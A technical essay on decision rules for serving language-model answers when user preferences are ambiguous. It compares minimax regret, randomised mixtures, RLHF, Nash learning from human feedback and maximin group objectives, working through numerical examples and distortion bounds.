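The best-known objection to minimax regret comes from Herman Chernoff, who pointed out in 1954 that adding an option can change the planner's choice among the existing ones, even if the planner doesn't choose the new option. Suppose our developer must always serve the same answer. The brief answer has a smaller maximum regret than the detailed one, 0.285 against 0.363, so the developer chooses it. Now suppose the developer could also serve a bulleted answer, which is worse than the brief answer by 0.6 in the state where the brief answer does best, and better than the detailed answer by 0.2 in the state where the detailed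 answer does best. The maximum regrets become 0.485 for the brief answer, 0.363 for the detailed one and 0.6 for the bulleted one, so the developer switches from the brief answer to the detailed one, although the bulleted answer is never served.

The economist Amartya Sen replied that nobody can judge such an axiom without considering the context of the decision. Manski argues that the effect on welfare is what matters, and that minimax regret need never lead to a *dominated* choice, one that is no better than some alternative in any state and worse in at least one. This defence achieves little under ambiguity, because the alternatives may not be dominated either. In our example no mixture of the two answers is dominated, and Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed data, no rule a planner could follow is dominated.

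A better reply is that the bulleted answer is relevant because it shows that more welfare was achievable in one of the states. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes eight axioms from Stoye that together imply minimax regret. One of them allows a new option to change the choice among the old ones only if it beats all of them in some state, as the bulleted answer does. The objection still matters in practice for language models, because a prompt has countless possible answers and the developer decides which ones to consider.

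### Is it acceptable to randomise?

A random mixture gives identical people different treatments, which conflicts with the common view that a planner should treat them identically. Manski replies that the mixture does treat them equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment. Democracies usually also insist on equal treatment afterwards. For example, people with the same income, deductions and exemptions pay the same tax. But democracies have accepted lotteries for jury service, tax audits and, during the Vietnam War, military conscription.

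Montiel Olea and colleagues raise a more practical concern, that policymakers may find it hard to give a new policy to only part of a population. This matters less for a language model, which already samples its answers. But the developer must generate text in a way that preserves the mixture. If the model always returns the most likely answer, the 56% mixture becomes an always-brief policy, and maximum regret returns to 0.285.

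Mixing also produces evidence that can guide later choices. In Manski's *adaptive diversification*, the planner applies the minimax-regret rule to each new group of people, using what earlier groups have revealed. He imagines a school district that knows its pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average and is considering a new preparatory programme. At first, the average under the programme could be anything from 0 to 4 years, so under the rule the district enrols (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of pupils. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first year, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 years and raises the share of the next group enrolled to 40%. Over the next three years the share rises to 50%, 70% and 100%.

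Unlike in an ordinary experiment, no group has to accept a worse policy for the benefit of later ones. A developer could do the same with the two answers, but only by measuring how much users benefit from the answer they receive. If the developer just collects more anonymous comparisons, the range for the average will stay almost as wide, so the mixture will hardly change.

### When should the developer follow the estimate?

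So far, the developer has known the win rate exactly. Stoye's 2012 paper adds sampling error, and Opocher's review sets out the resulting rule. The planner has a normally distributed estimate, with standard error σ, of the average effect in the people studied. The effect in the people to be treated may differ from the studied effect by up to k. If k is at most √(π/2) × σ, or about 1.25σ, the planner should simply choose the treatment that the estimate favours. If k is larger, the planner should choose the first treatment with probability

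Φ(estimate / √(2k²/π − σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If k is as large as the whole outcome scale, the planner should toss a coin.

A noisy estimate varies from sample to sample, so a rule that follows it is already somewhat random. Stoye's formula adds just enough noise to bring the total variance up to 2k²/π. Suppose labellers' ratings put the brief answer ahead by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. If users' average preference can differ from labellers' by at most k = 0.05, the developer should always serve the brief answer. If k = 0.1, the developer should serve it 79% of the time.

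The formula also applies to the win-rate example, where the range for the average has the same width for all win rates between 8% and 92%. Here k is half that width, or 0.324. The standard error is about 0.68/√n after n comparisons, so the developer should follow the majority only if there are six comparisons or fewer, though this threshold is rough because the normal approximation is poor for such small samples. With 1,000 comparisons and a win rate of 52.9%, the formula gives the brief answer 56% of the time, just as it does when the win rate is known exactly. Almost any realistic dataset is therefore large enough for ambiguity to matter more than sampling error.

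In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Kohei Yata extends the result to planners with many estimates. He applies it to a programme in Burkina Faso that built schools in villages whose scores reached a cutoff. The data are most informative about villages near the cutoff, so the effect of lowering it is ambiguous. Yata assumes that villages with similar scores have similar enrolment rates. Under plausible versions of this assumption, the minimax regret choice is not to build schools in the highest-scoring fifth of the villages below the cutoff.

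Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when ambiguity is large enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret, and all of them randomise for at least some data. These rules can lead to quite different policies. The authors favour the one that randomises least often. Its probability of choosing a given treatment rises linearly from 0 to 1 between two finite values of the estimate, whereas Stoye's formula always leaves some chance of either treatment.

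In our example, if the brief answer wins 74% of a very large number of comparisons, no possible population would be better off on average with the detailed one. Stoye's formula still gives the detailed answer about 10% of the time, for no benefit. The least-randomising rule always gives the brief answer here, and it matches U/(U − L) when win rates are less one-sided. For a developer with plenty of data, the least-randomising rule is the better choice.

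Another approach changes how the planner counts losses. Under ordinary regret, a 50% chance of losing 0.2 is as bad as losing 0.1 for certain. *Mean square regret* squares the loss before averaging, so the gamble scores 0.02 and the certain loss 0.01. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, minimise the largest value of this measure. The best rule always gives both treatments to some people, in the proportion

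exp(2at) / (1 + exp(2at)),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The number a is about 1.23 without ambiguity and falls as ambiguity grows. If the estimate is one standard error above zero and there is no ambiguity, the first treatment goes to 92% of people. If ambiguity lowers a to 0.5, the share is 73%. So a developer who dislikes large mistakes has a reason to mix answers even when the data would eventually reveal the better one.

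### The mixture that training produces

RLHF also produces a mixture of answers, but for a different reason. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive a formula for a prompt with two possible answers. If people prefer answer y with probability p(y), the best policy under RLHF or DPO satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/λ).

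Training raises the win rate to the power 1/λ. Slocum and colleagues report that λ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference policy gives each half the time, a model trained with a λ of 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

(Here λ applies to the reward that RLHF estimates, which is β times utility. With a choice sharpness of 10, a λ of 0.1 on this scale equals 0.01 on the utility scale of the earlier examples.)

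The table compares this mixture with the minimax-regret one, again with a reference policy that gives each answer half the time.

| Brief wins | Minimax-regret share of brief | Trained share, λ = 0.1 | Trained share, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52.9% | 56% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 71% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 74% | 100% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a win rate of 52.9%, the trained policy's maximum regret is about 0.22 with a λ of 0.1 and 0.285 with a λ of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the minimax-regret mixture. The trained mixture also does not depend on how much the developer knows. If the developer learned that everyone slightly prefers the brief answer, the best policy would always give it, but training with a λ of 0.1 would still give it only 76% of the time. If the reference policy gave the brief answer only 10% of the time, training on the same comparisons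 would produce a policy that gives it 26% of the time.

A λ of about 0.5 would bring the trained share close to 56%. But a penalty this heavy would also keep the model from fully learning what most people agree on. Suppose 90% of people prefer an answer that the reference policy gives only 1% of the time. With a λ of 0.5, the trained model would give that answer only 45% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues' method, *Soft Preference Learning*, avoids this by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards variety in the policy's answers, and the other, with weight λ, keeps them close to the reference policy. The formula becomes

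π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/α) × p(y)^(1/α).

With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, the brief answer gets 56% and the answer that 90% of people prefer gets 97%. Slocum and colleagues designed the method to make answers more varied and to represent minority views, but a developer choosing between two answers could also use it to minimise regret.

They also give a reason not to spread answers too widely. In the dialogue dataset they used for training, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If that is right, strongly favouring the majority helps remove the errors, much as a vote does. But this reasoning assumes that the population is closer to the uniform one than to the mixed one, which the developer can't establish from anonymous comparisons.

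## What share of the best possible average welfare can preference training secure?

The minimax-regret mixture is designed for one prompt and one win rate, but a training method has to work for any list of answers and any population. Gölz and colleagues find what share of the achievable welfare three methods secure in the worst case: RLHF; DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their model; and an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback.

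In their model, one prompt has a finite list of answers, and each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Randomly drawn users compare pairs of answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, all with the same choice sharpness β. The method turns these comparisons into a policy that must stay within the KL limit τ. Its *distortion* is the largest value that the ratio

(best average welfare within the limit) / (average welfare of the learned policy)

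can take in any population, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method always secures at least half of what was achievable. The benchmark is the best single policy within the limit, so distortion ignores whatever users lose because they all receive the same policy.

Distortion comes from voting theory, where Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 to measure how much welfare a voting rule loses by using only rankings. Alipour and Goyal (2026) explain in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that if voters rank candidates without error, the Borda count has unbounded distortion, and even the best deterministic rule has a distortion that grows with the square of the number of candidates. This bound is useless for a language model, which can give countless answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming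 that utilities are linear in a set of features, so its bounds depend on the number of features instead. Gölz and colleagues rely on the noise in people's choices. Users with weak preferences choose less consistently, so win rates contain some information about how strongly people feel.

### The share that no method can exceed

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

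(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when the list of answers is long. This is about 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.53 for a β of 5 and 5.0 for a β of 10. The share of welfare that a method can guarantee is therefore at most 92%, 39% and 20% respectively.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no information. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of users get 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the special answer and the majority picks it 47.5% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer. The special answer averages 0.048 and each of the others 0.0095, a ratio of 5, but the developer can find the special answer only by luck because every comparison has 50% odds. With 100 answers, the special answer's average is 4.8 times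 the average from choosing at random. Brodkey and colleagues note that the bound holds for every sample size, even if the developer uses earlier results to decide which pairs to ask about.

If each user makes several comparisons, the developer could in principle notice that a few people choose the special answer every time. The bound then applies only to methods that meet a weak voting axiom. The axiom requires that, with m answers, any answer that loses to every other by majority gets a probability of at most 1/m. Both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL limit satisfy it. But if the majority's utilities rise very slightly, the special answer narrowly loses to all the others, so these methods can give it a probability of at most 1/m even though it is the best answer on the list.

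### Training as a game

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024. NLHF uses no reward function and treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, each policy produces an answer, and a random user picks the one they prefer. A player's payoff is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. NLHF looks for an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. Because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against every permitted policy.

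If one answer beats every other by majority and there is no KL limit, NLHF always gives that answer. Sometimes no such answer exists. Suppose a third of users rank brief above detailed above bulleted, a third rank detailed above bulleted above brief, and a third rank bulleted above brief above detailed. If they choose reliably, brief beats detailed, detailed beats bulleted, and bulleted beats brief, each by two to one. A reward function can't represent this cycle because it ranks the three answers in a single order. NLHF gives each answer a third of the time. For a real language model, developers approximate the equilibrium by *self-play*, training the model against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

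Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion exactly matches the lower bound. Their proof traps the curved Bradley–Terry formula between straight lines. If a user gets utility u from answer x and v from answer y, then

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ g × u − h × v,

where g = β/4 is the slope of the curve at zero and h = σ(β) − 1/2 is the slope of the straight line from its midpoint to its value at the largest possible utility difference. For a β of 10, g is 2.5 and h is 0.5.

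To prove the inequality, first take a user who prefers x. The curve flattens out as u − v rises from zero, so it lies below its tangent at zero, and the left side is at most g(u − v). Since h is no larger than g, this is at most gu − hv. For a user who prefers y, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at differences of −1 and 0, so the left side is at most h(u − v), which is also at most gu − hv.

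Both sides can now be averaged over all users and over the answers that two policies give. If W is average welfare, the win rate of policy π against policy π′ exceeds one half by at most

g × W(π) − h × W(π′).

Let π be the NLHF policy and π′ the best permitted policy. Because π wins against π′ at least half the time, g × W(π) − h × W(π′) can't be negative. W(π) is therefore at least h/g of the best achievable welfare. The ratio g/h is the formula for the lower bound.

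This argument requires only that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, so it works for the KL limit and many other restrictions. It also works regardless of how often each pair appears in the data, as long as there are enough comparisons to estimate every win rate.

The guarantee also holds for training with a KL penalty, but the benchmark becomes the best policy that is no further from the reference than the trained policy is. A heavier penalty therefore lowers the benchmark too. Gölz and colleagues decided against using this benchmark in their definition of distortion because a method that always returned the reference policy would get a perfect score of 1.

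### Why RLHF does worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF serves the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then always above NLHF's and is at least about β when β is large. They also show that it is at most the square of NLHF's distortion. Alipour and Goyal later proved an upper bound of twice NLHF's distortion, which is tighter when β exceeds about 3.8. Their result applies when people compare all pairs equally often.

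| Choice sharpness β | NLHF's distortion | RLHF's is at least | RLHF's is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

Some developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a voting rule called Copeland. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper limit for Copeland as for Borda. They also prove that, for large β, any method that always picks a single answer from rounded win rates has a distortion of at least about 5β/8. NLHF can do better because it can mix answers.

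With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. The proof uses populations like this one, where β is 10:

| | Share of users | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average welfare | | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

Suppose answer C is the best by far, but the reference policy gives it so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can give it a noticeable probability. The developer can then choose only between A and B. When users compare these two directly, 73% choose A. Suppose also that C appears in the data thousands of times as often as either of them, so nearly every comparison that involves A or B is against C. B wins 0.050% of these comparisons, because a few users like it very much, and A wins only 0.035%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and RLHF moves almost all of the probability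 to B, which gives about 1/220 of the welfare that A would. NLHF uses the direct comparison and chooses A.

This example is fragile. If both policies could give C just 1% of the time, the ratio would fall from 220 to about 10. The example also depends on people comparing answers very different from those the reference policy gives. In the standard procedure, the starting policy writes the compared answers, so they resemble the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF's distortion can be in that case, only that it can still reach about β.

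RLHF's distortion has no limit if the developer draws the two answers in each pair jointly, so that some pairs are much more common than others. Suppose three types of user are equally common and there is a long chain of answers. The first answer gives everyone 0.33. Each later answer gives nothing to whichever type was best off under the previous answer, and gives the other two types slightly more than before. With a β of 10, the second answer gives the three types 0, 0.47 and 0.47. It beats the first in 54.5% of comparisons, although the average falls from 0.33 to 0.31. The third beats the second in 58% of comparisons and averages 0.28. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the reward model gives the last answer the highest score, and that answer's average welfare approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

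Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models by fitting the same formula that reward models use, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### How close is a typical case to the worst case?

In the example with a brief and a detailed answer, the brief answer wins 52.9% of comparisons when β is 10. Without a KL limit, RLHF and NLHF both always give the brief answer, which yields an average welfare of 0.40. The best single policy achieves 0.60, so the ratio is 1.5, well below the limits of 10 for RLHF and 5 for NLHF. When β is 5, both methods choose the detailed answer and the ratio is 1.

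A ratio close to 5 requires a very unusual population. The sandwich inequality is nearly exact only if everyone who prefers the served answer gets close to 0 from both answers, and everyone else gets 0 from the served answer and 1 from the other. In our example, type 1 users get 0.6 from the brief answer, so the inequality is very loose.

No population does worse than the bound, but the bound doesn't predict how well a given population will do. It also doesn't show which method will do better for that population, since here the two methods produce the same policy. Brodkey and colleagues tested NLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons in which people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. In this case β is infinite, so the bound is too, yet NLHF's distortion averaged 1.28 even in the worst-served of six groups.

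NLHF is also optimal only when the list of answers is long. With two answers and no KL limit, choosing by coin toss always secures at least half the welfare of the better answer, because utilities can't be negative. NLHF always serves the majority's choice, so with a β of 10 it may secure only a fifth of the better answer's welfare.

A developer who knows the win rate can do better still. If the brief answer wins 52.9% of comparisons, always giving it can produce a ratio as high as 3.8. Giving it 57.5% of the time keeps the ratio below 1.74 in every population with that win rate, by the same kind of calculation as in the last section. This policy is almost the same as the minimax-regret mixture, which gives the brief answer 56% of the time.

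### Ratios and differences

Distortion and regret can disagree about which mistakes are serious:

| Population (β = 10) | Best answer | Served answer | Ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special answer and 4.8% minority | 0.048 | 0.0095 | 5.0 | 0.038 |
| Brief and detailed answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

Regret here is relative to the best single policy. A ratio doesn't show how much welfare is at stake. In the first population, users lose most of the available welfare, but little was available. Regret has the opposite weakness, because a regret of 0.038 looks harmless even when it is four-fifths of the welfare users could have had. For a developer who wants to improve average welfare over many prompts, regret is the better guide, because the loss in the second population is five times as large.

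A ratio guarantee also gives only a weak limit on regret. With a β of 10, NLHF may lose four-fifths of the best achievable welfare, so its regret could be as high as 0.80. Brodkey and colleagues prove a limit on the difference itself, by applying the sandwich argument to how far each user falls short of their favourite answer. For a whole population, NLHF's regret against the best permitted policy is at most

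(g/h − 1) × (average welfare if everyone got their favourite − best achievable welfare).

If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, NLHF loses nothing, whereas the ratio guarantee allows a loss of 80%. In our example the second factor is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, so regret is at most 0.48, which is more than twice the true figure of 0.20.

Ratios also depend on what counts as zero. If every utility in our example were 0.1 higher, the brief answer would average 0.50 and the detailed one 0.70. Regret would still be 0.20, but the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. Users would make the same choices, so the developer can't learn from comparisons which ratio is right. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures welfare as the gain over choosing between two options at random.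 On this scale the brief answer scores −0.10 and the detailed one 0.10. The difference is still 0.20, but a ratio of these numbers would be meaningless.

A distortion bound is therefore easiest to interpret when zero has a natural meaning, such as an answer that is no better than no answer. This is difficult if some answers do harm, because zero then has to represent the most harmful one. Suppose the developer adds a dangerous answer and compresses the old utilities into the upper half of the scale to make room. The brief answer now averages 0.70 and the detailed one 0.80, a ratio of only 1.14. But the differences between the old answers have halved, so β must double to 20 to explain the same choices, and NLHF's distortion bound rises from 5 to 10.

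### How sharp are users' choices?

The guarantee depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that making a labeller's choices twice as noisy is equivalent to halving every difference in quality. A labeller who used to judge a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so only 75% of the time. The developer can't tell from the choices alone whether people choose carelessly or hardly care which answer they get.

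Fixing the utility scale solves this problem in principle, because σ(β) is then the probability that someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. Gölz and colleagues suppose that people get such a choice wrong 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and NLHF's distortion 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But the distortion rises to 3.46 if people make this mistake once in a thousand choices, and to 4.61 if they make it once in ten thousand. Measuring such rare mistakes would take thousands of comparisons between answers that the developer already knows are at opposite ends of a user's scale. The model also assumes that everyone is equally reliable.

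The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably (as β grows) because win rates then depend less on how strongly people feel, as the running example showed. When β is small, the distortion is close to 1, but differences in win rates are tiny, so sampling error matters more. If some permitted policy would beat the learned one by a margin of 0.02 (its win rate minus its loss rate), the guaranteed welfare falls by up to 0.004 when β is 10 and by up to 0.40 when β is 0.1.

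Because Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately, their guarantees require many comparisons of every pair of answers to the same prompt. They leave for future work whether the results still hold when a model generalises from one prompt to another, and whether a little extra information about users would allow a better guarantee. They also stress that high average welfare is necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population.

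## Should a single policy minimise average regret or the regret of the worst-off group?

A policy can maximise average welfare while one group bears the whole loss. In the running example, always giving the detailed answer does this. Type 2 users get their favourite answer, while type 1 users, who are 60% of the population, each lose 0.2. A developer who knows both types' utilities and shares, but can't tell which type a given user is, must decide how much weight to give each type's loss.

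### Four objectives, four policies

If the policy gives the brief answer with probability b, expected utility is 0.4 + 0.2b for type 1 users and 0.9 − 0.8b for type 2 users. Each group's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with always getting its favourite answer, which is 0.2 × (1 − b) for type 1 and 0.8 × b for type 2. Four common ways of weighing these regrets, or the underlying utilities, lead to four different policies.

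| Objective | Share of brief answers | Type 1 utility (regret) | Type 2 utility (regret) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 0% | 0.40 (0.20) | 0.90 (0) | 0.60 |
| Lowest average squared group regret | 9% | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.58 |
| Smallest maximum group regret | 20% | 0.44 (0.16) | 0.74 (0.16) | 0.56 |
| Highest minimum utility | 50% | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.50 |

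Minimising average group regret is the same as maximising average welfare, because the average welfare users would get from their favourite answers is 0.72 whatever the developer does. Under either objective, the best policy always gives the detailed answer. Both objectives give a loss the same weight however much the person who bears it has already lost.

Squaring each group's regret makes large losses count for more, as in mean square regret, except that here the losses belong to different groups. Minimax group regret counts only the loss of the group that loses most, however small that group is. In the example, minimising it raises b until both types lose 0.16.

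Maximin utility compares users by the utility they get, regardless of what they could have had. Type 1 users have the lower utility under the detailed answer, so the policy gives brief answers more often, until both types have a utility of 0.50. This raises type 1's utility by 0.10 and lowers type 2's by 0.40. Someone who accepts this exchange believes that any gain to the group with the lowest utility outweighs any loss to a group that remains at least as well off.

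### Degrees of regret aversion

The choice between the average and the worst-off group doesn't have to be all or nothing. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, study a planner who minimises the population average of

(group regret)^α,

where α is at least 1 and measures the planner's *regret aversion*. An α of 1 gives average regret and an α of 2 gives squared regret. In our example, the share of brief answers is 13% when α is 3 and 18% when α is 10, and it approaches the minimax figure of 20% as α grows.

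Their planner has trial data on many covariates but can use only some of them to assign treatment, for legal or practical reasons like those described earlier. A developer who knows the labellers' types but not the users' is in a similar position.

For α = 2, the best rule treats people whose usable covariates are w with probability

E[τ² × 1{τ ≥ 0} | w] / E[τ² | w].

Here τ is the treatment's average effect on people who share all their covariates, including those the planner can't use, and 1{τ ≥ 0} is 1 when τ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If the treatment is the brief answer, its effect is 0.2 for 60% of users and −0.8 for the rest, so the formula gives 0.024/0.280, or about 9%.

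Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, for any α above 1, the best rule is fractional if the treatment helps some people with the same w and harms others. Under the always-detailed policy, for example, type 2 users have no regret. Adding a 1% chance of the brief answer raises their regret to 0.008, which is negligible once squared. It also slightly lowers type 1 users' regret from 0.2, which noticeably reduces its square. The developer should therefore give at least a few brief answers, even though there is no ambiguity about the population.

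Regret aversion can also change the choice when the developer must serve one answer to everyone. If type 2 made up only 10% of users, the brief answer would have the higher average welfare, 0.55 against 0.45. But its average squared regret would be 0.064, compared with 0.036 for the detailed answer, so a developer with an α of 2 would serve the detailed one.

A planner with this objective dislikes inequality in regret. Kitagawa and colleagues measure that inequality by adapting an index that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 for inequality of welfare. They find the level of regret that, if everyone had it, the planner would consider as bad as the actual distribution. The index is the percentage by which this level exceeds average regret. With an α of 2, the always-detailed policy has an average regret of 0.12 and an index of 29%, which makes it as bad as a regret of 0.155 for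 everyone. Making 9% of answers brief raises average regret to 0.137 but lowers the index to 8%, so the equivalent regret falls to 0.148. The minimax policy gives everyone the same regret, but at 0.16 this planner considers it worse than either of the other two.

### Mentoring and aspirin

Kitagawa and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a randomised trial of mentoring for disadvantaged adolescents in Germany. Mentoring improved an index of labour-market prospects for adolescents of low socio-economic status and worsened it for those of higher status, perhaps because mentoring took the place of time with their parents. The planner in their example can't use status to decide who gets a mentor.

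| Share mentored | Regret, low status | Regret, higher status | Average regret | Inequality index (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Mentoring every adolescent maximises average welfare. The best share to mentor is 88% when α is 2 and 82% when α is 3. Based on these rounded figures, minimising the largest group regret would mean mentoring about 75% of adolescents.

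Equalising regret here conflicts with helping the disadvantaged. Mentoring 88% of adolescents instead of 100% lowers the higher-status group's regret by 0.03 but raises the low-status group's by 0.08. If low-status adolescents have worse prospects with or without a mentor, a planner who cares about the worst-off in absolute terms would mentor everybody.

To learn such a rule from data, Kitagawa and colleagues estimate every treatment effect, correct the estimates much as a doubly robust score does, and choose the treatment shares by weighted least squares. They prove that the rule's average squared regret exceeds the minimum by an amount of order 1/n, where n is the number of people in the trial. The result requires that a fixed number of parameters can describe the best rule and that the estimated effects become accurate quickly enough as n grows.

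The rate is fast because small errors in a fraction do little harm. In our example, the excess is 0.28 times the square of the error in b, the share of brief answers, so it is 0.0028 if b is off by ten percentage points and 0.0007 if it is off by five. The minimum, about 0.022, doesn't shrink with more data. The result applies only to large samples, unlike Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound for empirical welfare maximisation.

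They also apply the method to 18,304 patients from the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome is whether a patient was dead or dependent on others after six months. The data include 39 covariates, but they allow a hypothetical doctor to use only age to decide who gets aspirin. Aspirin's estimated average effect is beneficial at every age from 39 to 92, so a doctor who maximises average welfare treats everyone. The squared-regret rule treats between 25% and 75% of patients at most ages, and close to half of those aged 75 to 85.

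Taken literally, this rule randomly denies many patients a treatment that helps on average. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that a fraction can also serve as a probabilistic recommendation. A fraction near one half is perhaps most useful as a warning that age alone is a poor basis for the decision and that the doctor should look at the other covariates.

### Who counts as worst off?

The group with the lowest utility may have little to gain from any policy. Suppose a few users belong to a third type that gets a utility of 0.05 from the brief answer and 0.04 from the detailed one. These users always have the lowest utility, so maximin always gives the brief answer. Each of them gets 0.01 more than from the detailed answer, but each type 2 user gets 0.8 less than from their preferred answer. Minimax group regret still gives the brief answer 20% of the time, because the third type's regret is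 never more than 0.01.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, make the same argument about prediction. A common way to fit one model to several groups is to minimise the largest group error. If one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, this method fits the model to that group and may produce poor predictions for the others. Mo and colleagues first fit a separate model to each group to find the smallest error achievable there. They then fit one shared model that minimises the largest difference between a group's error and that group's minimum. They apply the method to kidney-transplant data from hundreds of medical centres, each of which can be treated as a group.

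This guarantee holds even if the groups' shares change. No single model can do better on a mixture of groups than giving each group its own best model, so a policy's regret against the best single model for any mixture is at most its largest group regret. In our example, a policy with 20% brief answers loses at most 0.16 to the best single policy whatever the share of each type, while the always-detailed policy would lose 0.20 if all users were type 1. The 20% policy is also the minimax-regret choice for a developer who knows nothing about the shares. Mo and colleagues extend the guarantee to unseen groups by treating the observed groups as a sample from a wider population, provided that the observed groups approximate the new ones well enough.

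Minimax group regret is therefore a sensible choice when the developer doesn't know how common each type is. When the developer does know, ignoring the shares can greatly increase average regret. If type 2 made up 1% of users, the minimax policy would still give the brief answer only 20% of the time. Average regret would be 0.16, twenty times the 0.008 from always giving the brief answer. The squared-regret policy would give the brief answer 86% of the time, with an average regret of about 0.03. It protects the minority less than the minimax policy does, but the amount of protection depends on how many users it makes worse off.

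A planner can also define the worst-off without naming any groups. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, maximise the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. An α of 1 gives average welfare, while an α near zero gives maximin. The people in this fraction can change with the policy, since a treatment that helps some may harm others.

In American job-training data, Fan and colleagues found that policies aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% also performed fairly well by other welfare measures, while policies aimed at the bottom 80%, or at the average, could cause substantial losses for the bottom 25%. However, the best policy can be sensitive to the chosen share. If we apply the criterion to users' expected utilities in our example, the best policy gives brief answers 50% of the time for any share below 75%, and never for any share above 75%.

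### Fine-tuning for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the maximin objective to preference fine-tuning. They sort labellers into groups, fit a reward model to each group's choices, and train one policy to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups, with the usual KL penalty. They motivate the method with a theorem that gives a lower bound on how far standard RLHF falls short of a group's own best policy. The bound is larger when the group's choices are more distinctive and when the group is smaller.

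The theorem shows that some groups lose under a single reward model, but it doesn't show that a maximin policy would remove the loss. It measures a group's loss against a policy made for that group alone, and in our example no single policy can match that benchmark for both types.

One experiment with maximin training used film reviews and GPT-2, an early language model. Most of the labellers wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted concise text and didn't care about tone. Standard training produced very positive text and ignored conciseness. A review can be both positive and short, so this failure was avoidable. Maximin training works best when groups care about different qualities, as they did here, but it can't resolve a conflict between groups that want opposite things.

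*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) supports worst-case training by proving that an average objective can ignore a small set of hard-to-satisfy preferences, while a minimax objective doesn't. But maintaining many reward models takes substantial resources, and *MPO* (2025) lists MaxMin-RLHF among methods with notable practical limitations.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid explicit reward models and replace the lowest reward with the largest regret. Their method begins by finding hidden types, for which pairwise choices may not be enough, as an earlier section explained. It starts with several copies of the model, one per supposed type, and alternates between two steps, a procedure known as *expectation-maximisation*:

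1. For each labeller, calculate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's estimated share multiplied by the probability that the type's policy assigns to all of the labeller's choices.
2. Update the shares, and retrain each type's policy by DPO, weighting each labeller's choices by the probability that the labeller belongs to that type.

For example, suppose two types are equally common and a labeller has made three choices. If the first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second type's policy gives each 0.4, the labeller belongs to the first type with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89%.

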